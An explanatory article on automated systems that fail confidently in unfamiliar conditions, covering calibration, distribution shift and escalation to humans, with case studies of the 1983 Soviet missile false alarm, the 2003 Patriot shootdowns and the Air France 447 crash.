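# Deployed automated systems that failed confidently in novel conditions

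## What it means for a system to fail confidently

A confident failure is a wrong output that an automated system gives with a high certainty score, or acts on with no sign of doubt. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, Arizona, a driverless taxi hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later, a second taxi from the same fleet hit the same pickup. The software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, according to *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) by Waymo, which operated the taxis. Neither taxi had a passenger, and nobody was hurt.

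A novel condition is a situation that was absent or rare in the data, rules or tests engineers used to build the system, such as a pickup facing the wrong way behind a tow truck. Documented failures in such conditions range from missile-warning computers in 1983 to driverless cars and software agents in 2026, and include autopilots and hospital software. Most terms for these failures come from machine learning, in which a program learns its rules from examples instead of a programmer writing them.

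### Confidence scores and calibration

A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs might compute a raw number for each label, then rescale the two numbers so that both are positive and they add up to 1. Its answer is the label with the larger rescaled number. That number usually serves as the confidence score, which a system attaches to an output to indicate how likely the output is to be right. The rescaling does not guarantee that answers scored 0.95 will be right 95 times in 100.

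Calibration is how closely a model's confidence scores match its actual rate of success. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. A perfectly calibrated model satisfies P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1, where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y the true label and P̂ the confidence score. Real models are not perfectly calibrated, and researchers usually measure the discrepancy with expected calibration error, where zero is perfect. They sort predictions into bins by score, find the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

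A good calibration figure describes averages, so it guarantees less about individual predictions than it seems to. A forecaster who announced the yearly average chance of rain every morning would be well calibrated but would not help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model can likewise be well calibrated if it outputs the overall base rate for every input, even though its outputs give no indication of which inputs it will get wrong.

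Guo and colleagues tested several ways of correcting a badly calibrated network after training. They assumed that the data for training, tuning and testing all came from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of cases in the same proportions. That assumption is not guaranteed to hold for systems in daily use.

### How data in use can differ from data in training

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it receives in use. It takes several forms, some of which are easier to detect from the inputs alone than others.

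The inputs may change while the right answer for each stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a vision model that was trained on daytime images and then has to work at night. The brightness and contrast have changed, but the correct label for a bicycle is still "bicycle".

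Label shift is a change in how common an outcome is. Influenza produces much the same cough in January as in July, but far fewer of the people coughing in July have it. A program trained on winter patients will therefore overdiagnose flu in summer.

The meaning of an input can also change while the input looks exactly the same, which is called concept shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates this with the names of soft drinks in the United States, which vary by region. An order for a "coke" can mean a cola in one place and any fizzy drink in another. The chapter also gives an extreme case in which every cat becomes a "dog" overnight and every dog a "cat", while the photographs stay the same. No check on the photographs could reveal the change.

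*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied milder versions of this failure in software that answers only when its score is high enough, including programs that sort users' requests by intent. When requests that fitted no category rose to 30% of the traffic, precision (the share of given answers that were right) fell to 0.753, against a default target of 0.90. When the new proportions were known exactly, a correction raised precision to 0.935, but the software then answered only 45.5% of the traffic. A change in what the inputs meant was worse, because the inputs alone gave no information for correcting it. At a severity of 5%, recalibrating with freshly labelled examples restored precision to 0.913 by answering roughly half as much of the traffic, and at 10% the recalibrated software gave no answers at all.

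A shift can also exist without any change in the world. The textbook describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It was short of healthy older volunteers, so it took its healthy samples from university students. The two groups would have been easy to tell apart because they differed in age, hormones, diet and much else besides the disease. The data was therefore mismatched with real patients before anyone used the product.

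Operators have two main tools for spotting a shift. A drift monitor checks many inputs or outputs over time, so it needs a run of cases before it can raise an alarm. For shifts in meaning of 2.5% severity, Priye and colleagues found that monitoring detected only 11.3% within 2,000 probes. An unfamiliar-input detector (called an out-of-distribution detector in research) checks whether each individual input resembles the training data.

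### Passing the decision to a person

Unless it is designed to decline, a machine learning model always makes a prediction, even when that prediction is likely to be wrong, as Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) observe in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. The idea of letting models decline dates back to at least 1970. In its simplest form, the system acts when its score is above a chosen threshold, and a person decides when the score is below it. An agent may run a command or ask first, a moderation program may block a comment or refer it to a person, and a diagnostic model may give a diagnosis or refer the case. Guo and colleagues wrote in 2017 that control should pass to doctors whenever a diagnostic network's confidence is low.

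Escalation is the general term for passing a decision or control from the system to a person. It is self-triggered if the system starts it because of something it has measured about its own state or input, so a driver grabbing the wheel unprompted does not count. In a handover, the person takes over continuous control, for example of an aircraft or a car. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises a driverless vehicle but does not drive it. A fallback is the safe action, such as braking or stopping, that a system takes by itself when it cannot continue.

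*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes two reasons for a system to decline to answer. The input may be ambiguous, lying where the possible answers overlap, or novel, lying where there was little or no training data. A low confidence score is a natural sign of ambiguity. A threshold on that score catches novel inputs only if they also score low, and they may not.

### A worked example

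Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores 1,000 familiar inputs at 0.95 each and gets 950 right, so it is perfectly calibrated on them. Its owner has set it to escalate anything that scores below 0.90. The classifier then scores 1,000 unfamiliar inputs at 0.95 each, but gets only 600 right.

| | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
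| Score on each | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Right | 950 | 600 |
| Wrong | 50 | 400 |
| Escalated (score below 0.90) | 0 | 0 |
| Gap between score and accuracy | 0 | 0.35 |

The classifier escalates nothing and 400 errors pass, even though the rule works as written. Moving the threshold does not help, because at any setting up to 0.95 no inputs go to a person, and at 0.96 all 2,000 do, including the 1,550 that the classifier had right. If unfamiliar inputs made up only a tenth of the traffic, overall accuracy would fall from 95% to 91.5%, and the owner would see the drop only by checking answers against the truth.

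A gap of 0.35 is plausible. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image models, most of them pretrained on satellite images or ordinary photographs, on overhead images with simulated cloud, motion blur and sensor noise. On clean images the average calibration error was about 0.04. At the third of five cloud levels it was 0.40 for the satellite-trained models and 0.24 for the general-purpose ones. Under the heaviest cloud, mean accuracy fell to 0.15 and the models were still overconfident. The researchers also tried setting aside the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence. As the images got worse, the benefit shrank to nothing, and for the most overconfident models it turned negative. The cloud was synthetic, and the team trained only a small final layer on each model, so full retraining might give different results. But the same thing can happen with real data. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant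 Selective Classifier?* (2025), whose tests included cancer-detection images from a hospital system absent from training, describes models that abstain on low confidence as becoming "over-confidently wrong" under shift. It recommends pairing them with safeguards such as shift detection.

How much calibration a model loses when the data shifts depends on the model and the shift. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and Dillon, 2019), an early large comparison, found that the usual corrections after training fell short on shifted data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) reported that newer image architectures lost less calibration under shift than older ones. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) covered 420 models trained on eight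 tasks with realistic shifts, such as a change of scanner. Models adapted from foundation models, large networks already trained on broad collections of data, were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. However, methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data. An owner who has measured calibration only on familiar data therefore does not know how much a shift will reduce it.

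### When there is no score to read

Many fielded systems have no single confidence score, or their makers never published it. Waymo gave none for the Phoenix collisions. Researchers often don't report on confidence either. Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 152 papers on models for satellite and aerial imagery and found none that reported a calibration metric. In accounts of real accidents, "confident" therefore often describes behaviour. It means that the machine kept operating as normal, raised no alarm and did not request help, regardless of what it computed internally.

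That makes it important to look for other signs of trouble and trace what happened to them. In some failures, no part of the system detects a problem, as with the 400 errors in the invented example. In others, one part detects a problem but nothing acts on it. In still others, the system sends an alert, but it comes too late or the person who gets it cannot work out what to do.

One accident can fit more than one of these patterns. In March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's reconstruction of the final seconds, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the labels and predicted paths that the software assigned to her, but no confidence scores. The software identified an emergency 1.2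 seconds before impact. By design, it then suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator in the driver's seat, so a signal existed during that second but triggered no action. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the operator to respond usefully.

Three questions therefore apply to every case, whether or not the system had a score:

1. Did any part of the system register the trouble?
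2. Was that signal connected to an action?
3. Could whoever received it respond correctly in the time left?

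## Missile warning and air defence errors, 1983 to 2003

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. Twenty years later, during the invasion of Iraq, American crews of the Patriot air defence system accepted two wrong identifications and shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

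### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

The computers in Petrov's bunker processed data from Oko, a set of satellites that watched American missile fields for the glow of rocket exhaust. The Soviet Union already had radars that could detect warheads once they rose above the horizon. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, estimated that those radars gave up to 15 minutes of warning and that the satellites might extend this to about 30. The military had put Oko into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

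Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". He also said that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the computers would confirm it. He gave TIME much the same account in 2015, in an interview that the AI Incident Database has reposted. Both statements are his recollections from at least 30 years after the event. The rating is the closest thing in this case to a confidence score, but nobody could have checked it against real attacks because no American attack had ever taken place.

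The usual explanation for the alarm is sunlight. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 km up and viewed Montana at a very shallow angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But Forden and colleagues calculated that on that night a line from the satellite to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana pointed straight at the sun. High clouds, with little air above them to absorb the light, could have reflected it into the satellite's infrared sensors. As different clouds caught the sun, the computers would have counted separate launches. This kind of reflection can happen only near an equinox, and Oko had been in service for less than a year.

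Forden and colleagues offered the sunlight explanation as their own inference ("the guess now") and did not claim to know that there were high clouds over Montana. They supported it by noting that the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite the following year to watch the same missile fields from a different angle. Later accounts, including one from Russia Matters, present the explanation as established fact.

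Petrov's reasons for disbelieving the alarm also come from his own recollections. He expected an American attack to involve far more than five missiles. Radar operators told him they had detected nothing. He knew the new system had flaws, and he found it suspicious that the alert had passed so many checks so cleanly.

The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it may seem. The satellites were supposed to detect a launch about 15 minutes before the radars could, so a real missile would not have appeared on radar at first either. Petrov decided in less than five minutes, according to a note printed with *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001), a reprint of the same article. The number of missiles gave him a better reason for doubt, because he was relying on his knowledge of American strategy and not on any sensor. Even so, he later put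 the odds at 50-50, and he felt sure only when 23 minutes had passed and nothing had happened.

Accounts differ on what he did next. The BBC article says he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, but it also says he telephoned army headquarters to report a malfunction. These statements can both be true if he reported the fault and not an attack. According to Russia Matters, the alerts had already gone to the General Staff automatically, though Forden and colleagues considered this only possible. Either way, several levels of command were above him, so the popular claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war goes beyond the evidence. His word is not the only evidence for the false alarm, because Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, disclosed it in the 1990s.

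No part of the satellite system is known to have detected a problem. All the doubt about the alarm came from Petrov, who received it because his job was to validate alarms, not because the system had itself triggered an escalation.

### Bainbridge's argument about automation

Also in 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, published *Ironies of Automation*, which gives reasons to expect most people in Petrov's position to do worse than he did. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

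Her argument starts with designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much of the job as they can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, often with little support. These tasks amount to watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Someone who has only watched the controls for a long time may have become a beginner again, as later happened with airline pilots who lost practice at manual flying. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge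 reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. People usually take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

Operators also need to know what is going on. Those who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who has to step in suddenly has had no chance to do this, so a quick decision will be based on very little information.

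Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the display, but somebody must still notice when the alarm fails. Checking the computer's decisions is even harder. Engineers install the computer because it makes decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator cannot retrace how it reached them in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable overall. Bainbridge argued that if the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, the person monitoring it has "an impossible task".

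Her remedies depend on how much time there is to respond. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For slower failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practised on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, so training should teach general problem-solving strategies. The systems that need human help least often may therefore need the most spending on training.

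The paper bases its argument on other people's studies, so it doesn't estimate how often operators will fail. The argument doesn't fully apply to Petrov. He was deputy head of the department that handled the warning system's algorithms, and Russia Matters reports that he spent most of his time refining its software, so his knowledge was in regular use. He also made the kind of overall judgement that Bainbridge thought a monitor could still make. He could not retrace the computers' processing, but he could consider whether a five-missile attack made sense.

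### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot batteries in Iraq were mainly there to shoot down ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that American Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the invasion. Nine were ballistic missiles, and the other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18.

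The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first loss. On 22 March 2003, as the Tornado began to descend on its return to base in Kuwait, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

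The computer also took into account whether a target answered a coded signal called "identification friend or foe", or IFF. The Tornado did not answer because its IFF equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using, and the inquiry judged that this had made the accident more likely. The classification rules counted silence as evidence of a missile, although a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would also be silent.

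According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had little other information because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry described the battery as operating "autonomously" because of this isolation, but the crew launched the missile themselves.

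Patriot training had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement when they fired. The British inquiry listed those rules among the causes of the shootdown.

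Much less is public about the second loss, an F/A-18 shot down in April after a Patriot system classified it as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, published a summary of its Patriot review but kept the full report classified. The summary gives no timeline for the F/A-18 and does not describe what the Patriot crew saw. These official accounts therefore do not support claims that both Patriot crews had only seconds and a single display. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute.

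The Defense Science Board described Patriot's general operating protocol as "largely automatic" and said the army had trained operators to trust the software. The board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. In Iraq, however, there were nine missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

This resembles the label shift in the flu example. Real targets were so rare that the two mistaken shootdowns made up 18% of all engagements, even though they amounted to only one for every 20,500 friendly flights. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would mean changing the software, displays and training. It also called for repairs to the encrypted IFF system, which had performed poorly in many earlier exercises, and for better information sharing between air defence units.

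According to Hawley, operational tests well before 2003 had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training never covered it. Crews rehearsed fixed drills, and the army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

Hawley cautioned against blaming the operators too much, since they had done what they were trained to do. He said the problem began with "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate functions without enough regard for the effect on people and expect operators to handle whatever is left. That is close to the first step of Bainbridge's argument. Her point about fading skill fits less well, because these crews seem never to have learned to question the classifications.

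### Why Petrov could overrule the machine

Petrov had only minutes more to decide than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. He also had knowledge that did not come from the satellites, including an idea of what an American attack would look like and experience of the software's weaknesses. The Patriot crew had a symbol and an unanswered IFF signal, both of which wrongly suggested that the aircraft was hostile. By waiting, Petrov reduced the warning time for leaders elsewhere, whereas the Patriot crew believed that a missile was about to hit them.

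He also broke the rules, which required a decision based on the computers' readings. He told the BBC that his colleagues were all professional soldiers trained to obey orders, and that any of them would have raised the alarm. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, argues that engineers tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, although their systems can't work without it. Petrov is a good example, but by his own estimate he was also lucky. If the missiles had been real, the same reasoning could have left the Soviet leadership with only about half of its warning time.

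Petrov had both more time and more knowledge, so these two cases cannot show how much each difference mattered. Both cases are also well known because of how they ended. A fair estimate of how often people improve on a system's confident classification would have to include crews who held their fire when the display wrongly marked an aircraft as hostile, and operators who overruled a correct classification.

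The British inquiry found that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A general rule requiring a short wait might therefore have saved the aircraft, even if the crew never doubted the system's classification. But it would also have delayed the response to the nine real missiles, at least eight of which Patriot intercepted.

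## Air France 447: an autopilot hands control to an unprepared crew, 2009 to 2026

Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The Airbus A330's computers detected bad data almost at once and disconnected the autopilot. Two copilots took over an undamaged aircraft in level flight, and it hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later. The Soviet warning computers and the Patriot system, by contrast, had given their operators wrong answers with no indication that they might be wrong.

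The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigation agency. The report relies heavily on the flight recorders, which search teams recovered from the seabed 23 months after the crash.

### How ice corrupted the airspeed readings

An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, open tubes that face the oncoming air. A computer calculates the speed by comparing the pressure in the tube, which rises as the plane flies faster, with the pressure of the surrounding air. The A330 has three probes, each heated to keep ice out and connected to a separate measuring system. But in some storm clouds at high altitude, ice crystals enter a tube faster than the heater can clear them. The pressure in the tube then drops, and so does the calculated speed. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

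The computers calculate other readings from the speed, so those go wrong too. In an example from the BEA, ice causes an A330's indicated Mach number (its speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) to fall from 0.8 to 0.3.

| | True value | Indicated value |
|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Airspeed (knots) | 272 | 97 |
| Altitude (feet) | 35,000 | about 34,700 |
| Outside temperature (°C) | −54 | −31 |
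| Wind (knots) | 30, headwind | 249, tailwind |

Three probes protect an aircraft against the failure of one. The A330's flight control computers normally use the middle of the three measured speeds. If one speed differs too much from the others, the computers discard it and average the remaining two. If those two then differ too much, the computers discard both. They also check whether the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

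This arrangement treats agreement between sensors as a kind of confidence score. That score can be misleading because all three probes fly through the same cloud, and two iced probes can give similar wrong readings. The BEA studied 13 earlier incidents in which an A330 or the similar A340 lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. In two of them, an autopilot came back into use while it was receiving two matching but false speeds. In another two, the automatic thrust control never disconnected, and engine fan speeds swung between 48% and 100% of their reference value.

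### The handover

At 02:10 UTC, flight 447 was at 35,000 feet, at night, in cloud and light turbulence. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier to rest. The 32-year-old copilot in the right-hand seat was responsible for flying the aircraft. The 37-year-old copilot in the left-hand seat had more than twice as many flying hours, but the captain had implicitly chosen the younger man as his stand-in. The younger copilot was uneasy about the weather and had suggested several times that they climb out of the cloud.

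Two of the three airspeed readings fell sharply within about a second and a half. The autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05 with a loud warning, and the automatic thrust control disconnected a few seconds later, leaving the engines locked at their last setting. The copilot flying the plane said he had the controls. In the terms used for other automated systems, the autopilot escalated on its own and handed control to a human.

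The crew also lost the A330's protection against stalling. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, becomes too large and it loses lift. In normal mode, the flight control computers keep that angle below the stalling point even if a pilot pulls the stick all the way back. Without reliable airspeed readings, the computers switched to a mode called "alternate 2B", in which a pilot could stall the aircraft and the only remaining safeguard was a warning. Pitch control worked much as before, but sideways movements of the stick now moved the control surfaces directly, so the copilot had to correct every roll himself.

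The check that triggered the change of mode was designed specifically to detect blockage of several pitot probes, so the computers had come close to identifying the cause. But the cockpit message screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and the crew had to work out what linked them. The screen also displayed a maximum speed but no minimum.

Meanwhile, the aircraft was automatically transmitting maintenance messages to Air France. About three hours after the crash, a maintenance officer read them and said the trouble seemed to be in the pitot probes. He knew of similar cases in aircraft that had flown through storms. The copilots had far less time and less useful information.

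### The 46 seconds before the sustained stall warning

A gust rolled the aircraft 8.4 degrees to the right in the first two seconds. The copilot at the controls responded with large side-to-side stick movements and also pulled back. Within about ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees up, compared with 2.5 degrees in cruise. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, a rate it could reach at that height only by losing speed.

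The BEA considered the flying pilot's first pull on the sidestick fairly easy to understand. The autopilot's disconnection had startled him, and the iced probes had made the display show a loss of about 300 feet of altitude, which he may have tried to regain. The BEA could not establish why he kept pulling. He may have been concentrating on the roll, or following his earlier plan to climb without fully realising it. He never told his colleague what he was trying to do.

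The stall warning, a synthetic voice repeating "stall" followed by a cricket-like noise, sounded twice in these first seconds, for 0.9 and then 0.4 seconds. The angle of attack that triggers it depends on Mach number, and at cruising speed the A330 normally flies about 1.5 degrees below that threshold. When ice pushed the measured Mach numbers down, the threshold jumped to about 10 degrees and the warning stopped. The BEA's reconstruction implies that the crew lost about four seconds of warning as a result. The other copilot asked what the noise was, but neither man pursued it.

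Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the copilot in the left-hand seat said that they had lost the speeds. He was essentially right, and there was a procedure for this fault. Its first steps, which crews memorized, included switching off the automatic systems and setting a fixed pitch and thrust. Neither copilot called for the procedure. Air France's manual reserved these first steps for faults that dangerously affected the flight, and pilots generally associated that condition with the risk of hitting the ground.

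The left-seat copilot read out the messages on the screen, then saw that the plane was climbing and told his colleague several times to go down. The flying copilot agreed and lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

The "C-chord", an alert that an Airbus has left its selected altitude, also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds, 31 of them without a break. One of the pilots eventually pressed a lit amber button, possibly to silence the C-chord, but that button cancelled a different alert. The button that would have stopped the C-chord was right beside it, but was not lit.

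The left-hand display showed the correct speed again after 29 seconds. The left-seat copilot then switched the flying copilot's display to the third measuring system, apparently hoping to give him a valid speed. That system was still iced up, and the one it replaced was about to recover, so the switch prolonged the fault on that display.

The crew would have needed to do very little to keep the aircraft safe during this period. The BEA ran a simulation up to 02:10:54, three seconds after the sustained warning began. With no input from the flying copilot, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed only slightly. The crew would still have had to make some correction for the roll.

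The crew could not have left the aircraft alone indefinitely. The engines were locked at a fan speed of 84%, when level flight required 95%, so the aircraft would have slowed down. In alternate 2B it had no natural tendency to lower its nose as it lost speed, so it would eventually have stalled even if nobody had touched the stick. But no display showed wrong speeds for more than 61 seconds. A fallback that kept the wings level and held a suitable pitch and thrust for a minute might have kept the aircraft safe until the speed readings were correct again.

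### A warning that stopped as the stall got worse

At 02:10:51 the stall warning started again and sounded for 54 seconds. The aircraft was at about 37,500 feet and still climbing. Air France's stall procedure called for reducing the angle of attack and applying full thrust. The copilot at the controls applied full thrust but kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

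Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning. The BEA thought they might never have taken it in. It cited studies suggesting that people under a heavy workload can fail to respond to a rare alarm, and that sight tends to override hearing when the two seem to conflict. The A330 did not display the angle of attack, and the mark for stalling speed disappeared from the speed scale when the computers rejected the speeds. Apart from a general warning light that also came on for many other faults, nothing on the displays confirmed the spoken warning.

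Other cues wrongly suggested that the aircraft was flying too fast. It had started to shake, which on an A330 happens only near a stall, but the copilots' theoretical training had taught them that shaking could also mean excessive speed. Around the time of the warning, the speed display also showed the aircraft accelerating, partly because the reading had just jumped back up as the ice cleared. The copilot who was flying later said he had the impression they were going fast, and he cut the thrust and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

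The flight director, a pair of crossbars on each pilot's main display that show how to steer to follow a chosen path, may have misled him too. The crossbars vanished when the speeds disagreed, but came back automatically when enough of the data seemed valid again. Before the fault, they had guided the pilots to hold 35,000 feet. When they returned shortly before the sustained warning, they were set for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, and they stayed on the displays for 49 of the warning's 54 seconds. The BEA considered it likely that the flying copilot tried to follow them. If so, this was a smaller case of an automated system failing confidently, after the autopilot had already given up control. Following the airspeed procedure would have meant switching the crossbars off.

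The captain returned at about 02:11:42. The stall warning stopped within seconds, although the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees.

A rule intended to prevent false alarms silenced the stall warning while the aircraft was still stalled. The sensors that measure angle of attack need enough air flowing past them, so the computers treat their readings as invalid whenever all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots. The stall warning uses only valid readings. In such a deep stall, air no longer entered the pitot probes head-on, and the measured speeds fell below that limit.

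This also meant that the stall warning came back on when the flying copilot pushed the nose down, as he needed to, because the measured speed rose and the angle readings became valid. It could stop again when he pulled up, the reverse of how the warning normally works. The BEA found that on at least two occasions he appeared to have reacted to the renewed warning by pulling up. The warning came on ten more times after 02:11:45.

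Silence from the stall warning could mean either that the wing was not stalled or that the computers could not tell. The Tornado's failure to answer the Patriot's identification signal had been ambiguous in the same way. The BEA suggested that it might help to keep the stall warning working regardless of measured speed, but it doubted that the intermittent warning decided the outcome. By the time the captain returned, it was probably too late to recover.

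The captain had not seen how the aircraft got into this state, and the copilots could only tell him that they had lost control and did not understand why. None of the three identified the stall. The recordings end at 02:14:28.

### How other crews coped

In all 13 earlier incidents that the BEA studied in detail, the autopilot disconnected by itself and the aircraft stayed within its safe limits. Apart from five deliberate descents, altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. Most crews held the aircraft steady or took it lower.

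The BEA found no evidence that any of the 13 crews had carried out any part of the unreliable-airspeed procedure, including its memorised steps. A second comparison used crews' reports and statements from 17 similar events, two of which were also among the 13. Few of those crews had called for the procedure. Some found it hard to choose a procedure with so many warnings, while others saw no point in one for "unreliable" airspeed when they were quite sure the speeds were wrong. Many considered the stall warning inconsistent with the situation.

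The copilots of flight 447 were therefore typical in omitting the procedure and giving little weight to the first stall warning, but their long, steep climb was unusual. The closest precedent is a November 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM, which was left out of the 13 because the BEA had no report from the crew. After at least two probes iced up, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them all the way, and the nose rose to 13 degrees. However, they pushed the nose down hard each time the stall warning sounded. The ride was violent, but the aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

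Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew that the airspeed probes could ice up and were working on better ones. Air France had fitted the new model to its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. But they considered the risk under control, because there was a procedure for it and no aircraft had strayed far from its path in earlier incidents. They did not notice that crews were not using the procedure.

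Thirteen safe outcomes were weak evidence of safety. If each event had carried a hypothetical one-in-ten chance of a crash, all 13 would still have ended safely about a quarter of the time.

An older accident bears on whether the autopilot should have disconnected. In December 1974 the crew of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 did not switch on the heating for its probes, which iced up, and the plane crashed. The displays had shown a very high speed, so when the stall warning shook the control column, the pilots thought the shaking came from flying too fast. American investigators recommended reminding pilots to rely on pitch when they could not trust their speed readings. The pilots of flight 447 faced much the same confusion 35 years later.

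In February 1996 a Birgenair Boeing 757 took off from the Dominican Republic with a blocked airspeed probe, probably because of insects. Its autopilot stayed connected and raised the nose in response to a false high speed reading, while the automatic thrust control reduced power. By the time the crew switched the autopilot off, the aircraft was losing speed and height. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX later acted on a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor, with fatal results. Disconnecting the A330's autopilot was therefore a defensible choice, but the problem was that the only alternative was a startled crew.

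### Startle, surprise and training

Both copilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous training season, but the exercise differed greatly from the real event. It took place below 10,000 feet, and all three speed readings were wrong by a similar amount. There were therefore no fault messages, and the crew had to notice that the speed did not fit the aircraft's pitch and thrust. Air France pilots told the BEA that the exercise involved little or no surprise and that they expected to use the emergency procedure. On flight 447, the fault occurred unexpectedly and was accompanied by a stream of messages.

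The copilots' stall training had similar gaps. They had one or two simulator sessions when they first qualified on the smaller A320. These took place at about 10,000 feet, and the pilots expected the stall warning and had prepared their response. Neither had in-flight training in manual flying at high altitude, where the margin before the stall warning is much smaller. Bainbridge's point about fading skills applies only partly, because the copilots had never had much chance to learn this skill.

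Surprise is hard to reproduce in training. Airbus and Air France managers said that trainees soon learn the scenarios from one another and prepare for them. Simulators were also limited, because their data covered only conditions that test pilots had flown. They could imitate the approach to a stall but not a fully developed stall, and they did not indicate when an exercise had gone beyond the range of reliable data.

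The BEA tried to separate what was peculiar to this crew from what any crew might do. It regarded surprise in the first few seconds as a normal human reaction. It also found that for a crew to respond well to a sudden fault, the signs must be believable and noticeable enough to interrupt whatever the pilots are doing, the memorised actions must be automatic, and nothing else in the cockpit should suggest a different action. Most of these conditions were not met on Flight 447. The loss of the autopilot was far more noticeable than the loss of the airspeed readings, and the flight director crossbars suggested a climb.

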